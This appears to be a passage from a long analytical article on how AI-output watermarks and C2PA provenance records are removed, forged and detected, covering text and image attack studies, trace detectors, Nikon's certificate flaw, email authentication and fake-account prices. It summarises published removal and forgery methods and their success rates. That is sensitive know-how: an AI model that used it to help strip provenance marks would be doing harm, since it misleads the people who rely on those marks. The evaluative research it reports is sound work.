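None of these figures comes from Claude or Gemini. Nemecek and colleagues stress the difference between a published method and a company's deployment of it. They couldn't compare Claude's output with and without the watermark because users can't switch it off. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how strongly it applies the watermark, how it sets its detector's threshold, or whether it leaves highly predictable tokens unmarked. It does say that code generally carries less of the watermark, and it warns on its help page that some older models may not carry it reliably under every setting.

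A model whose next word is more predictable than Gemma's or Llama's produces a weaker watermark at the same settings, though a more sophisticated detector could pick up more of it. Google compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found that the watermark caused no loss of quality. But Google ran the comparison itself, published only combined results, and did not measure how well the watermark survives editing.

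Independent researchers can apply to join the private preview of Anthropic's detector, so they may eventually measure the deployed system. They would still need matched outputs from Anthropic to measure the effect on quality.

A private detector leaves evaders unsure whether they have removed a watermark, but customers then have to trust the provider's results. Luan and colleagues designed a partial remedy that lets an organisation have its text checked without showing it to the provider, and verify that the provider used the promised key. But they also found that someone with exact answers from the detector could assemble a text that tests positive even though the watermarked model never wrote it. A public detector would therefore make watermarks easier to forge as well as to remove.

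### Why any mark can be removed

*Watermarks in the Sand* proves that no watermark can be strong against an attacker who has two oracles. Zhang and colleagues use the term to mean that the proof takes the oracles' answers for granted.

The attacker uses the quality oracle to measure how well any response answers the prompt, at least up to the standard of the model that wrote the original. The perturbation oracle makes a random change to a response. Each change must have a reasonable chance of not lowering the quality, and a long series of such changes must be able to turn any good response into any other in a reasonable time.

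The attacker makes one change after another, keeping only those that don't reduce the quality. This process is called a random walk. After enough steps, the text is effectively a random choice from all the good responses, regardless of the starting text.

A usable detector flags only a small share of good responses, because otherwise it would constantly flag honest writers' work. If that share is 1%, the detector has about a 1% chance of flagging the text at the end of the walk. This holds for every watermark, since the attacker never needs to know which words the key favours.

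A model can watermark its text only when a prompt has more than one good response, because it hides the mark in its choice among them. An attacker can use the same alternatives to remove the mark, by changing the response into another good one. A designer who eliminated the alternatives to prevent this would also make watermarking impossible.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three watermarks for Llama 2, an open-weight model. Average detection scores started between 3.5 and 8.2 and fell below 1.65, the usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 judged the altered text slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a point on a scale from −1 to 1. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023) describes this as a proof of concept that is neither perfect nor very efficient.

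The theorem doesn't give how long a step takes or how many steps a particular case needs. The number of steps depends on how quickly the influence of the walk's starting point fades. This rate is described by m, a number between 0 and 1 that is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of possible changes. The number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − m), which is 10 if m is 0.9 and 10,000 if m is 0.9999. At three and a half minutes per step, roughly the time one method took in a later study, those would take about 35 minutes and 25 days, leaving aside the other factors in the bound. Nobody can calculate m for real text, because there are far too many possible responses.

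### How the attack fared in practice

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions. They generated 270 texts with three watermarks and tried seven ways of altering the texts, with up to 1,000 changes to each.

To test whether the walks had removed all trace of the original texts, researchers showed AI models an altered text and two possible originals. The models identified the right original in all 4,555 tests, though a few tests took a second or third model. If the walks had run long enough, the models should have had to guess.

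Judging quality also proved harder than expected. Volunteers compared 795 altered passages with their originals, and the researchers checked how well AI judges agreed with the volunteers. The best judge scored 77.4% on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The paper's abstract reports this as 77% accuracy. That judge was too expensive to run at every step, so the attacks used one that scored 69.8%. According to the volunteers, about a third of the changes this second judge approved had made the text worse.

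On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time. After people reviewed a sample of the successes and rejected those that had lost quality, the estimate fell to 10.5%. Some combinations of attack and watermark never succeeded, while the most successful still reached 49% after the review.

This is good evidence that following the theorem's recipe was slow and unreliable in 2025. It's weaker evidence that removal in general was hard, because complete mixing guarantees removal but isn't required for it. A text can lose its watermark long before it can no longer be traced to its original. The test of 4,555 pairs would correctly trace a careful paraphrase of an essay, for example, but the detector may find no watermark in it.

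The human review was also small, with ten volunteers and no more than 20 texts for each combination. The best judge was an adapted version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Harel-Canada and colleagues expected that better and cheaper judges might make the attack viable, and models have improved a great deal since then.

Small models trained to remove watermarks have since done so far more often and at lower cost. In one test in *RLCracker* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), such a model succeeded 98.5% of the time, compared with 6.75% for a large general-purpose model.

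The gap matters to somebody like the copywriter, who would lose $200 of future work if his client found him out. Suppose the client can run the detector. If the copywriter uses a tool that leaves the mark detectable 74% of the time, as the average attack on the Sandcastles texts did, his expected loss is $148, almost five times the $30 he saves by not writing the article. With a tool that fails 2% of the time, his expected loss is $4. If the copywriter has no detector himself, he may not be able to tell the two tools apart.

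### Attackers with a fixed budget

The theorem assumes that an attacker can continue for as long as necessary. Several papers from 2026 instead limit the attacker's effort and measure how often the attack succeeds.

*Look It Up* (2026) limits the attacker to changing 10% of a text's tokens. Its watermark both marks the text and carries a short message, which the attacker also tries to corrupt. The mark holds up fairly well against deletions and light paraphrasing, but less well against insertions. The paper excludes complete rewrites because anyone who can do one could often generate a new text with an unmarked model.

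Changing 10% of the words can weaken a watermark by much more than 10%. In the example with 120 favoured words out of 200, changing 20 words at random removes a tenth of the excess and lowers the score from 2.83 to 2.55, if each word counts independently. But many schemes use the preceding words to decide which words the key favours. If the preceding four matter, a word keeps its mark only if it and those four are all unchanged. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the score falls to 1.67.

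A designer can avoid this by favouring the same words throughout. The number of edits an evader must make then grows in proportion to the text's length, which has been proved for text that gave the model enough choice of words. However, a fixed list is easier for an outsider to learn from many samples. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* also describes a more general trade-off: the better a mark survives changes, the easier it is to forge. If a marked article still tests positive after somebody inserts a libellous sentence, the test seems to attribute the libel to the model.

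Diaa and colleagues examined watermarks based on the meaning of whole sentences. A program assigns each sentence a position on a map of meanings, and the key selects certain regions of the map. The model redrafts each sentence until it lands in a selected region. Rewording a sentence should usually keep its meaning, and so its position, roughly the same.

The attacker sees only the finished text and has a smaller model than the provider's. He may generate up to 64 alternative versions of each sentence. For a dozen sentences of 20 tokens each, that is at most about 15,000 tokens from a model small enough to run on a laptop. He succeeds only if the detector doesn't flag the result and the result keeps at least 90% of the content, as scored by another AI model. He succeeded on 33% to 48% of texts against four existing watermarks.

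The researchers then built more robust versions of two of these watermarks. The table compares one of them with the original, using a detector that flags 5% of unmarked texts.

| | k-SemStamp (older) | k-SwordStamp (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Success without access to the detector | 33.3% | 10.8% |
| Highest success with the detector and its key | 65.5% | 39.7% |
| Quality score of the marked text | 80.6% | 76.2% |
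| Sentences drafted per sentence written | 4.9 | 107.4 |

The newer watermark makes evasion harder, but the provider has to draft about 22 times as many sentences. Drafting them in large batches saves time but doesn't reduce the computation. The text also gets slightly worse for every customer, including those who don't want to hide anything. An AI company would have to decide whether stopping two-thirds of the previously successful evaders justifies the extra computation and the worse text.

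Here, access to the detector roughly doubled the success rate against the older design and almost quadrupled it against the newer one. Harel-Canada and colleagues found a smaller effect. If their attackers could have watched the detector's score and stopped at its lowest point, the average removal rate would have been 36% rather than 26%, before any check on quality.

Extra effort also brought diminishing returns. Against the newer design, an attacker with access to the detector and the largest budget got 85.4% of his texts past it, but only 46.5% of those kept enough of their original content. The more versions he searched, the further the successful ones strayed from the original. He lowered p in the cost formula by accepting a higher q.

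These results cover English news articles of up to 256 tokens, and AI models did all the scoring. Diaa and colleagues also point out that their attacker never checked quality along the way, so one who did might do better.

### What a removal rate should tell the reader

A claim that a tool removes 95% of watermarks is hard to judge without more information, such as whether the text is still good afterward. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on six kinds of watermark, including SynthID-Text, and counted a removal only if the text also passed an automatic quality test. The method that removed the most marks from news and web text ranked below ordinary rewriting by a language model once quality counted. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that the same method removes nearly 100% of marks, which sounds far more alarming without the quality test.

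Forging showed a similar gap. In tests on one family of watermarks, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of one method's forgeries, but only 47% to 64% also met the quality standard. Li and colleagues want researchers to report raw success, success with quality, and the attacker's access together. Diaa and colleagues add the attacker's budget, and argue that a watermark's robustness is best shown as a curve over varying levels of effort and quality standards.

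The right standard for judging a rewrite depends on what the evader needs. A student can hand in any essay that earns the same grade, which is how Zhang and colleagues define quality. Someone forging a leaked memo has to keep every name and figure, so Diaa and colleagues' test of preserved content fits that case better. A rewrite that changes a name or figure could therefore still work for the student but not for the forger.

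These studies count edited tokens or model calls, which makes the experiments repeatable. None of them measures how long a person would take to check that the rewritten text still makes sense, which matters more to most evaders. If about a third of the changes that an AI judge approves are harmful, someone still has to check. Checking one essay might take ten minutes. At that rate, checking 10,000 fake articles would take about 1,700 hours, or nearly a working year.

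A removal rate also needs to be compared with how often the detector misses marked text that nobody has altered. In Nemecek and colleagues' study, the detector missed 61% of unaltered, marked 200-token passages. A tool that returned such passages unchanged would therefore have a removal rate of 61%.

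## Image watermarks and the traces that removal leaves

Removing a watermark from a picture requires altering its pixels, and in 2026 researchers showed that a separate detector can often recognise the alterations. The picture then tests negative for the watermark but positive for an attempt to remove it. A student who rewords a thesis may leave no such trace, because they replace ordinary words with other ordinary words.

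### How a picture carries a watermark

A 400-token answer has at most 400 places for a text watermark, while a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has more than 786,000 colour values, and viewers won't notice small changes to any of them. Designers can therefore spread a faint pattern over the whole picture, and enough of it usually survives cropping or compression for a detector to find it. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), Google designed its watermark so that a matching detector can find it even in a screenshot.

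Since August 2026, Google has let users remove the visible mark from AI-made content, but the invisible mark stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). In October, Google released its detector for images and videos worldwide. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* that support for Apple's models will follow soon. An evader who has access to the detector can check whether removal worked, unlike most people who run a remover on Claude's text.

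Some programs add the pattern to a finished picture, which may be an ordinary photograph. Others put it in the random noise that an image generator turns into a picture step by step. The company can arrange this starting noise according to a secret key. To check a picture, the detector works backward to estimate the noise and looks for the arrangement.

Many detectors read the watermark as a string of bits and compare it with the string the company embedded. An unmarked picture should match about half the bits by chance. Evennou and Kijak (2026), in *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, tested a 256-bit watermark and required enough matching bits that at most one unmarked picture in a million would pass by chance. That threshold is 167 bits, so a removal tool has to change at least 90 of the 256 bits the detector reads. A ten-bit watermark could not meet this standard, because one unmarked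 picture in 1,024 would match all ten bits.

### Measuring the damage

The usual measure of quality loss in pictures is pixel error, which researchers report in decibels as the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255/e)

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and e is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two pictures. A difference of 2.6 gives 40 decibels, 8 gives 30, and 25 gives about 20, so a higher decibel figure means the pictures are more alike. In Evennou and Kijak's tests, adding a watermark left pictures at about 40 decibels, and the removal tools left them at 24 to 30.

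Pixel error can misrepresent how much an image appears to change. Rotating a photograph by two degrees changes nearly every pixel, but a viewer may not notice. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares patterns of light and dark in small patches instead of single pixels. LPIPS uses an image-recognition network to compare the features that people tend to notice, and a score of 0 means no difference. Two tools that Evennou and Kijak tested had almost the same pixel error, 29.5 and 29.6 decibels, but one scored 0.22 on LPIPS and the other 0.07.

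A good average can also hide serious damage in one place. Suppose a tool changes only a face that fills 1% of a news photograph, by 40 levels out of 255. The root-mean-square difference over the whole picture is only 4, which gives an excellent 36 decibels. Somebody who wants a crowd scene for a party invitation won't care, but a forger who needs viewers to recognise that face as a particular politician's can't use the picture. As with rewritten text, the loss depends on what the evader needs, which no automatic score measures.

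### What removal cost in benchmarks

*WAVES* (2024), an early benchmark, measured how much image quality was lost when each attack reduced watermark detection to a fixed level. That year, 298 teams entered a competition to remove watermarks from images. Ding, An and colleagues report in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* that the top five teams in each track removed the watermark from an average of at least 89% of images while keeping visual quality high. People checked the final rankings. But the teams made 2,722 submissions, about nine each, and got feedback that they wouldn't get from a private detector.

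A much larger comparison, *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks and processed more than 2.8 million images. No watermark survived every attack. The better ones survived moderate compression, blur and small crops, but many failed when the image was rotated slightly. Attacks that destroyed watermarks more thoroughly generally changed the image more, although tools designed for removal were more effective than general-purpose edits and did less damage to the image.

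The most destructive attacks used an AI model to redraw the picture. Watermarks added to finished pictures rarely survived this, while some of those set in the starting noise held up much better. StegaStamp, the most robust of the watermarks for finished pictures, altered them more visibly than its competitors did, a drawback for honest users.

Better watermarks can make removal more damaging to the image even when they can't prevent it. One attack always gets past the detector and then restores as much of the picture as it can. *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking* (2026) describes a watermark that this attack can defeat only with a large loss of image quality.

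### A detector for removal

University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* takes the opposite view, announcing a tool called UnMarker that it says can remove any AI image watermark. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) tested UnMarker and five other removal tools. In one test, UnMarker erased the watermark from all 186 pictures. But a detector trained to spot pictures processed by UnMarker recognised 99.92% of them.

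Goonatilake and Ateniese started with about 158,000 pictures, including photographs, artworks and AI-generated images. They left half unchanged and put the other half through a watermark removal tool. Then they trained a detector to tell the halves apart and tested it on pictures it hadn't seen. They also made ordinary edits, such as cropping and compression, to 20,000 pictures from each half so that the detector couldn't treat every edited picture as one that had been through the tool. Three of the tools they tested needed smaller collections, and for one of those they had only the pictures its creators had released.

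Each tool got its own detector, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean pictures. The six detectors recognised between 99.1% and 99.95% of the processed pictures. At a threshold that flagged only 0.1% of clean pictures, they recognised between 94% and 99.8%. A single detector trained on all six tools recognised 97.6% at the looser threshold and 82% at the stricter one.

The researchers also ran five of the tools on 150 watermarked pictures each. They checked whether each result had lost its watermark, stayed close to the original (an LPIPS of 0.35 or less), and got past the tool's own trace detector.

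| Removal tool | Watermark gone | Close to original | Trace not detected | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Watermarks in the Sand | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| NFPA | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| WatermarkAttacker | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

By the usual standard, which covers only the first two checks, 317 of the 750 removal attempts succeeded. Only one attempt passed all three checks. It used the image version of the random walk that Zhang and colleagues used to prove that any watermark can be removed. WatermarkAttacker performed worst, leaving the watermark in 149 of 150 pictures and adding a recognisable trace to all of them. These removal rates apply to one kind of watermark, and the tools may do better or worse on others.

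A detector like this might pick up an accident of the experiment. UnMarker's pictures had larger files, and file size alone distinguished them from clean ones about three-quarters of the time. But the detector did just as well when the researchers saved every picture in a format that made all the files the same size. They also processed pictures with lighter, harmless versions of what the other five tools do. The detectors flagged between 0.4% and 4% of those pictures, so light processing alone doesn't explain the result. Heavier processing might still trigger false alarms, even when it's harmless.

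### After a social media site has compressed the picture

Social media sites usually shrink and compress the pictures people post. Goonatilake and Ateniese simulated this and compared the detectors' scores for clean and processed pictures. Before compression, the UnMarker detector gave the processed picture the higher score 99.98% of the time. Afterwards it did so 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other five detectors stayed at 99.5% or better.

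Even plain JPEG compression weakened the UnMarker detector. In a separate test at the 1% threshold, its detection rate fell from 99.8% to 93% with moderate compression and 75% with stronger compression. At the 0.1% threshold, moderate compression cut it from 98% to 28%. Goonatilake and Ateniese expect that training on compressed pictures would recover much of the loss, but they didn't test this.

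The evader gets this help without any effort, because the site compresses the picture. A site could avoid the problem by checking each file when the user uploads it, before compressing it. But a journalist who later finds the picture on the site has only the compressed copy.

### When a cleaned picture is worse than a marked one

A watermark shows only that an AI model made or edited a picture, which is often innocent, but a trace of removal suggests that somebody wanted to hide the use of AI. Successfully removing a watermark can raise the expected penalty pS, because S may be much larger for concealment than for using AI.

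Suppose a landlord advertises a flat with an AI-made picture. If the site finds the watermark, it labels the picture, and he loses $10 worth of enquiries. If it finds traces of removal, it suspends his account, which costs him $300. With a free tool that always erases the watermark, removal pays only if the chance of detecting the trace is below one in 30. At UnMarker's 99.92% detection rate, his expected loss is almost $300. If compression cut that rate to 50%, his expected loss would be $150, and he would still do better to leave the watermark in. The dollar amounts are invented, and the example assumes that the site runs a trace detector. If it doesn't, removal saves him the $10.

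The site would also have to be sure enough to suspend him. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) warns that ordinary AI editing can destroy a watermark as a side effect. A landlord who only asked an AI editor to brighten the kitchen might end up with a picture that has no watermark and that a detector flags for watermark removal. Goonatilake and Ateniese call false accusation a central risk and would use the detector's score to choose which pictures to examine further, not as proof of removal.

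The landlord could also do what the copywriter did and use a model that adds no watermark. Evennou and Kijak ran their trace detector on 1,000 pictures from an open-weight image generator, and it flagged one. This is reassuring for honest users of such models, but it also means that a trace detector makes watermark removal harder to hide without deterring anyone from switching to a model that adds no watermark.

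### Keeping the detector up to date

All these detectors learned from examples of removal, so a new tool may get past them. Evennou and Kijak trained one general detector on four tools, and at a 1% false-positive rate it detected between 68% and 99.8% of their output. When they left a tool out of the training, the detector still did well on the two that damaged images most, but its detection rate fell to 13% and 37% on the two subtler ones. An evader with a private tool has an advantage, at least until someone collects examples of its output.

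Training a detector for a public tool seems to take little data. In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate detector for each of 23 ways of processing a picture, using only 100 processed examples for each. On average, the detectors recognised 83% to 88% of processed pictures at a 1% false-positive rate. Doubling the number of examples added at most about four percentage points.

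Running all 23 detectors at once would produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures and their mistakes are independent, about 21% of clean pictures will set off at least one. Twelve of the 23 removal methods were conventional changes to a picture's signal or geometry, which people may make for innocent reasons. Yang and colleagues didn't test how well their detectors distinguish removal from the compression that websites apply. A single detector for many tools, like the one Goonatilake and Ateniese trained, avoids accumulating false alarms across detectors but has to be retrained as a whole.

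An evader can also attack the trace detector. Goonatilake and Ateniese took 6,000 pictures that CtrlRegen+ had processed and, with full access to the detector, altered them further so that 99.97% got past it. They then trained a new detector on examples of the altered pictures, and it perfectly separated other pictures altered the same way from clean ones. When they attacked the new detector, 0.35% of the pictures got past it. In two more rounds of attack and retraining, the shares were 0.63% and then 1.38%.

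This favours the defender, but only after the first round, which may be too late to catch a fake photograph that only has to fool people for a day. The experiment also covered only one removal tool, and the researchers didn't check whether the watermark was still gone after the extra alterations. In a smaller trial, they looked for results that would pass all three checks and found none from 30 pictures. The 26 that had lost the watermark all showed a trace, and the other four showed no trace but still had the watermark.

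A better removal tool might leave no traces. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) reports no obvious, consistent traces after removal and calls detecting removal an open problem, although a trained detector can pick up patterns that aren't obvious to people. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that traceless removal is possible in an idealised model. Without knowing the watermark's key, the tool would have to keep everything that matters in a picture and replace the remaining detail with the kind of variation found in unwatermarked versions of the same picture. They don't know how to build such a tool for the image generator and watermarks they tested.

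## Stripping and forging signed records

Anyone can delete a signed record without altering the photograph, but forging one is much harder. The forger needs a signature that checking programs will accept, which means getting a trusted key or fooling a device that contains one. Someone who only wants to hide the use of AI can just delete the record.

### How signing and checking work

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports C2PA. According to C2PA's own explainer, the process then goes roughly like this:

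1. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. They can cover when and where it took the picture, any edits, and any use of AI.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, which would come out differently if anyone changed even one pixel, and adds it to the statements.
3. It signs the whole set with a private key, a secret number that only the camera holds, and stores the result in the file.
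4. A picture editor opens the file in a checking program. The program computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the record, and uses a matching public key to check the signature.

If both checks succeed, neither the picture nor the statements have changed since the camera signed them. The editor still needs to know whose key the camera used, so the file includes a certificate in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the key's owner. heise online's *Photo news* compares this to the padlock in a web browser, which depends on a certificate that the website has to renew regularly.

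The checking program trusts the certificate only if the authority that issued it is on a trust list. C2PA (2025) will list any authority that meets its requirements, and it keeps a second list of services that supply trusted time stamps. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that a program can use a time stamp to check whether a certificate that has since expired was valid when the camera signed.

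The picture can still be misleading, because a camera signs a photograph of a staged rescue the same way it signs one of a real rescue. The record also depends heavily on whoever signed last. If the editor crops the picture in a program that ignores C2PA and then exports it from one that supports it, the second program's signature implicitly authenticates the crop.

### What deleting and forging cost

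Deleting a record makes nearly every term in the cost formula zero. Unless a law forbids removal, even the expected penalty is small, because honest people also lose records by accident, which makes a missing record weak evidence of intent.

A record on an AI-made picture therefore can't expose someone who wants to hide how he made it. People who receive a picture from someone with nothing to hide can still learn from the record how it was made, provided the record is still attached when the picture reaches them.

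The incentives are reversed for a genuine photograph. The photographer wants to keep the record, and a liar who wants the same credibility has to forge one. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect attention to shift from marking AI content to authenticating what cameras capture. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in that outcome, but the incentives also support the prediction.

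Signers can make deletion harder. NSA (2025), in guidance written with Australian, Canadian and British security agencies, describes "durable" records, where the signer keeps a copy of the record online and embeds in the picture a watermark that leads back to the copy. An evader then has to remove the watermark as well. A fingerprint, a short code computed from the picture's appearance, can also lead to the copy, but different pictures sometimes produce the same code, so a person should check the match. Young and colleagues favour combining the record with a watermark, but still expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat all three methods.

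### What a missing record tells viewers

C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust a picture that has no record. It adds that it doesn't want to create a two-tier system in which unsigned pictures count for less. But a missing record can hurt a liar only if viewers count it against him, and they have good reason to do so only when most genuine pictures have one.

Suppose 1,000 pictures of the flood are circulating, of which 100 are fake, and nobody has forged a record.

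| Genuine pictures with a record | Pictures without a record | Share of those that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 50% | 550 | 18% |
| 90% | 190 | 53% |
| 99% | 109 | 92% |

If 100 of 1,000 pictures are fake and only genuine ones have signed records, the share of genuine pictures with records determines how suspicious an unsigned picture is. When half have them, an unsigned picture is only slightly more suspicious. At 90%, a viewer who rejects every unsigned picture avoids all 100 fakes but also rejects 90 genuine pictures, perhaps from people with older phones. In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, calls it a "potential dystopia" when viewers mistrust everything until someone authenticates it.

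Widespread trust also makes forging more rewarding, since a forger gains little from a signed record while most people ignore records. In the bottom row, a fake with a forged record would sit among 891 genuine signed pictures, and hardly anyone would question it.

### What platforms keep and show

The percentages in the table refer to records that reach the viewer, so a camera maker's work can be wasted if a website deletes the records. In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried a C2PA record, and posted it on eight social platforms. All eight deleted the record. Only YouTube gave any warning, in a description that viewers had to open, and the warning didn't mention AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee. The test used only one video, but the identical result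 on all eight platforms is probably not a coincidence.

A platform can also read a record, label the post and then delete the record. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, tested five platforms' labelling that same month with 516 posts of AI-made images and videos. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of the test posts. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

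Nobody in these tests was trying to evade labelling. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, from a standards body for the news industry, traces many of the failures to incompatible formats. Instagram seemed to look for an older, unsigned label that Meta's AI tools write, and to ignore C2PA. LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but couldn't interpret the version of C2PA that Google used. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube did label everything made with OpenAI's tools, so the method works when the AI developer and the platform implement it compatibly.

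Honest publishers can also strip signed records unintentionally. Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* describes a North American newsroom whose software removed the records from incoming photographs until staff persuaded the vendor to fix it.

These losses could undo most of the benefit of signing. If 90% of the genuine flood pictures start with a record but only a third of those records reach viewers, just 30% of genuine pictures still have one. About 14% of the pictures without a record are then fake, compared with 10% if nobody had signed anything.

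California law may change this. According to Young and colleagues, the state will require large platforms from January 2027 to keep signed records where technically feasible and to show users the reliable ones. From 2028, new cameras and phones sold there must give users the option to add them. Young and colleagues worry that the law's loose wording will also lead platforms to display unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.

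Legal duties don't guarantee quick compliance, though. After laws began requiring AI companies to offer checking tools in August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found that seven providers apparently had none. Only one of the remaining providers had a tool that recognised all the test images from its own AI.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon released software on 27 August 2025 that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Eight days later it confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered and suspended the service. Horshack had obtained a valid signature for a picture taken with a camera that lacked the signing feature. Within weeks, he also got his Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

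The camera cost $2,697 at the time, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). That is roughly what an attacker would pay for a device that can be tricked into signing fakes, not counting the skill needed to find the flaw. Few pranksters would pay that much for one picture, but a propaganda agency could easily afford it. A group that signed 100 fakes with the same camera would spend about $27 on each.

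About two weeks after confirming the flaw, Nikon told customers that it would revoke every certificate it had issued for the service, declaring them invalid before they expired. Until then it had only stopped new cameras from getting certificates. A camera that already had one could go on signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service.

Even after revocation, the fakes still passed because the available tools didn't check by default whether a certificate was still valid. When Horshack switched on that check, his false pictures failed. On 22 September, almost four weeks after the feature's release, an ordinary viewer could still have seen them pass. Nikon couldn't fix this itself because other people maintain the tools. Horshack asked the developers of one of them to make the check automatic.

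Revocation also hurts honest photographers. Nikon told its customers that the credentials on their pictures "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". If 1,000 of them had signed 50 photographs each, 50,000 genuine pictures would have lost their proof so that Nikon could invalidate a handful of fakes. Time stamps couldn't have kept the genuine credentials valid, because the flaw was there from the first day. If a thief had instead stolen a single key on a known date, everything signed before then could have remained valid.

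Young and colleagues don't think a conventional offline camera can produce a record that deserves high confidence. They want manufacturers to keep the key and the signing inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. Since version 2.3 of the standard, a certificate can show how secure the signing device is, so a checking program could treat a weak device's signature with more caution. Better hardware would make forging more expensive, and faster revocation would reduce what a forger gets for the money.

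### When email providers stopped accepting unsigned mail

Email shows what can happen when the recipient penalises a missing signature. The SPF standard lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, list the servers that may send its mail. A second standard, DKIM, adds a cryptographic signature to each message. A third, DMARC, lets the owner tell recipients what to do with a message if neither check matches the address in the "From" line.

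*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced that from 2024 Gmail would require authentication from anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to its users. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that Gmail slows down bulk mail that fails the checks. Unlike a proof-of-work puzzle, authentication requires little of an honest sender beyond setting it up. Valimail, which sells email authentication services, reports in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* that 2.5 million domains adopted authentication or a DMARC policy in the first 60 days of 2024.

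Tech360.tv reported that by October 2024, Google had counted 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer that year. An earlier, looser requirement had already cut them by 75%, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). If both figures count the same kind of message, less than 9% of the original volume remained.

But spammers can sign their mail too. Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024) reports on 17.8 million phishing emails that the security company Darktrace analysed. The senders of the 62% that passed had either set up authentication properly or used someone else's legitimate account or domain.

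Phishing overall didn't decline after the rules took effect. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report 4th Quarter 2025*, from the industry group APWG, counted 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. APWG counted 1.07 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. These figures are only an indirect guide to email because APWG counts fraudulent websites. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* reports that, among messages scanned by the internet company Cloudflare, the share that passed DMARC rose from 87.5% to 89.3% in a year, while the malicious share doubled from 5.4% to 10.7%.

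Authentication is better at stopping a criminal from using a bank's exact address, provided the bank tells recipients to reject mail that fails. Fewer than 8% of top domains had the strictest setting, according to BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection*. The article also reports large gains in countries with strict mandates. In the United States, the share of phishing emails that mail systems accepted fell from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2%, although better filters may explain part of the drop.

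A spammer who can't use the bank's address can buy a similar one for as little as a dollar. If he sends a million emails before providers block it, the address costs him a tenth of a cent per thousand emails. If they block it after 10,000, it costs him ten cents per thousand, more than ten times what the same number of pharmacy spam emails earned in 2008. The signature helps by giving providers a name to block, but they still have to block it quickly.

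Picture records have the same limitation. A checking program can confirm that a company signed a photograph, but that doesn't help much if the viewer knows nothing about the company.

### The price of a false identity

Signatures are only as reliable as the checks on who gets to sign, and people can pay to get past one common identity check. Social networks and shops often verify a new account by texting a code to a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell the use of their numbers to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

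University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

| Country | One verification | 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. The price difference matters to someone who needs thousands of accounts and earns little from each, but a single influence campaign may use only a few hundred. At these prices, 500 verifications would cost about $2,500 in Japan and $50 in Britain, and neither sum would stop a government.

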